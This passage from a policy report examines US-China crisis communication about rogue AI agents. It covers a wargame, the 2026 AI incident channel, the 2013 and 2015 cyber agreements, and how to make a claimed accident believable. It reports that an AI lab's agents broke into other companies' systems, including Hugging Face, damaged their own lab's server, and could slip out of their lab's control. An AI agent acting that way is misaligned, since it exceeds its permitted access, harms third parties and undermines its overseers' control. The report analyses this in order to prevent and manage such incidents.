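| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

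The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They were also uncomfortable waiting for better evidence, and said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action.

They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted ways to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was an accident. In all four runs they wanted the United States and China to set up a back channel about rogue agents before any crisis.

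The scenario treats China and a rogue agent as separate suspects. The incidents of 2026 suggest that an attacker could be both, because an agent could leave a Chinese lab without Beijing knowing. In that case, a player would be wrong to conclude that an attack from China was an act of war, or that a rogue agent had no owner who could stop it. Officials who trace an attack to a Chinese address still have to find out whether anyone in the government ordered it.

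The game is modest evidence. About 50 people took part, and nine of the twelve players in one group were junior analysts. The organisers also told the players the truth after a week. Hugging Face took nine days to learn the source of its break-in, even though the agent's owner cooperated and nobody had died. Rival governments might take much longer to learn the truth, if they ever did.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

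The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

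| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts mean nearly the same thing. The governments did not explain in either text what counts as an incident, who must report one or how quickly. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to AFP whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times. A lab that found one of its agents had entered a Chinese system by mistake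 would need to know whether to tell anyone, even though such a case might seem an obvious example of an incident.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government had explained how it would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Shortly before 27 November,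 UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed that date for the next AI dialogue.

The choice of officials may matter as much as the wording. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who handle trade, led the first dialogue, and preparations for the second also took place in the trade talks. They can reach both presidents, but they do not investigate break-ins. In Beijing the Ministry of State Security would probably examine a hacked lab, and in Washington the FBI, the NSA and CISA would share the work. A warning sent to the Treasury at night might take hours to reach someone who could check it.

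The armed forces have separate arrangements. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their navies discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*). Officers who already know each other could help in an AI incident, provided they have instructions for dealing with an intruder that is a private company's program.

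Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more room to approve the talks, though Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for now. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Beijing could see an American message about a dangerous Chinese agent as the start of a case for new sanctions.

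### The agreements of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on several ways to communicate about cyber incidents, so that neither side would mistake an incident for an attack. The two countries' computer emergency teams would share technical warnings. The centres that exchange notices about nuclear weapons would also handle questions about hacking, and the White House cyber coordinator would have a direct line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

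In the autumn of 2016, Washington used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but kept denying that it had interfered. The link was never likely to settle a dispute about what one side was doing on purpose.

Obama and Xi went further in September 2015, when each promised that his government would not carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The promise did not cover spying for national security or gaining access to infrastructure for use in a war. It would therefore bar stealing an AI lab's weights to help a rival company, but might not bar stealing them for military use.

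Chinese theft of company secrets did fall for a time. The American security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Criminal charges against Chinese officers, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the army may all have contributed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

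The 2026 channel is closer to the 2013 links than to the 2015 promise, because neither side has promised to stop doing anything. It may still suit accidents better than the 2013 links suited election interference. Russia did not want to explain what it was doing, but a government whose agent had accidentally broken into a rival's lab would usually be eager to explain.

### What would make an accident believable

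A guilty government would also like its rival to believe in an accident, so an apology alone proves little. Bayes' rule shows how much a message can help. Suppose that leaders who find a rival's agent in their lab think at first that there is a 90% chance that the rival's government sent it, or odds of nine to one. A message divides those odds by the number of times likelier an innocent government is to send it than a guilty one. With invented figures:

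| Message | Chance that an innocent government sends it | Chance that a guilty one does | Probability of an order, after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was not us" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| An apology that blames a malfunction | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| An apology with details that the victim can check | 60% | 5% | 43% |
| The same details, before the victim has noticed anything | 40% | 1% | 18% |

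The apology without details barely changes the leaders' minds. The detailed one works better because a spy who sent it would lose access they want to keep, whereas a government whose agent strayed has no such access. The apology should list the accounts the agent used, every system it entered, and anything it left behind or copied, so that the victim can remove the agent completely.

The victim can check some of this against its own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face became confident they were looking at the same break-in partly because login details in OpenAI's files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Such a match shows whose agent it was, but not whether anyone ordered the break-in.

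Evidence about whether anyone ordered a break-in would have to come from inside the lab. The sender could show the agent's task, its reasoning record, and signs that it had attacked many unrelated targets or harmed its own lab. OpenAI's agents had entered other companies' systems and broken one of OpenAI's servers, which would make little sense in a secret operation against Hugging Face. The sender could also stop using the model, as OpenAI did on 25 July when it halted all training and use of its unreleased model. In a close race, such a halt would set a state back, although a rival would need some way to confirm it.

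Much of this evidence is secret for good reason. Records of an advanced agent at work would show a rival how capable it was, and probably how the lab's network was laid out. OpenAI could invite outside investigators it trusted, but Washington would not let Chinese investigators spend six days inside an American lab. The two governments might agree in advance on a few experts from other countries, who would read the records and report only whether they found an order to break in. A very careful intelligence service could forge such records, so the experts' report would reduce suspicion but not remove it.

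Leaders also have to be honest about the parts of an incident that embarrass them. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course by wind, but American officials called it a spy balloon and shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. Months later General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said it was a spy balloon but that the wind had probably carried it off its planned path. Beijing seems to have been right about the wind, but few in Washington believed it once they had decided the rest was false.

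If governments accept accidents as an excuse, spies will start to use it. As a partial remedy, the two countries could agree that whoever owns an agent must stop it, help clean up, delete what it copied and pay for the damage, whether or not anyone ordered the intrusion. RAND's players wanted to take similar steps regardless of who was responsible. These duties would be a small burden for an innocent government, while a guilty one would lose its access and any copied data it had not already hidden.

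The timing is harder to fix, because labs would have to find their own stray agents before the victims do, and OpenAI did not. On 17 July an OpenAI executive could have sincerely told Hugging Face that the company had nothing to do with the break-in, and would have had to retract the statement three days later. Between Washington and Beijing, a denial like that could ruin the credibility of the later confession. When the other side calls on the first night, officials would be safer saying that they do not know yet, naming the labs they are checking, and promising another call at a fixed hour.
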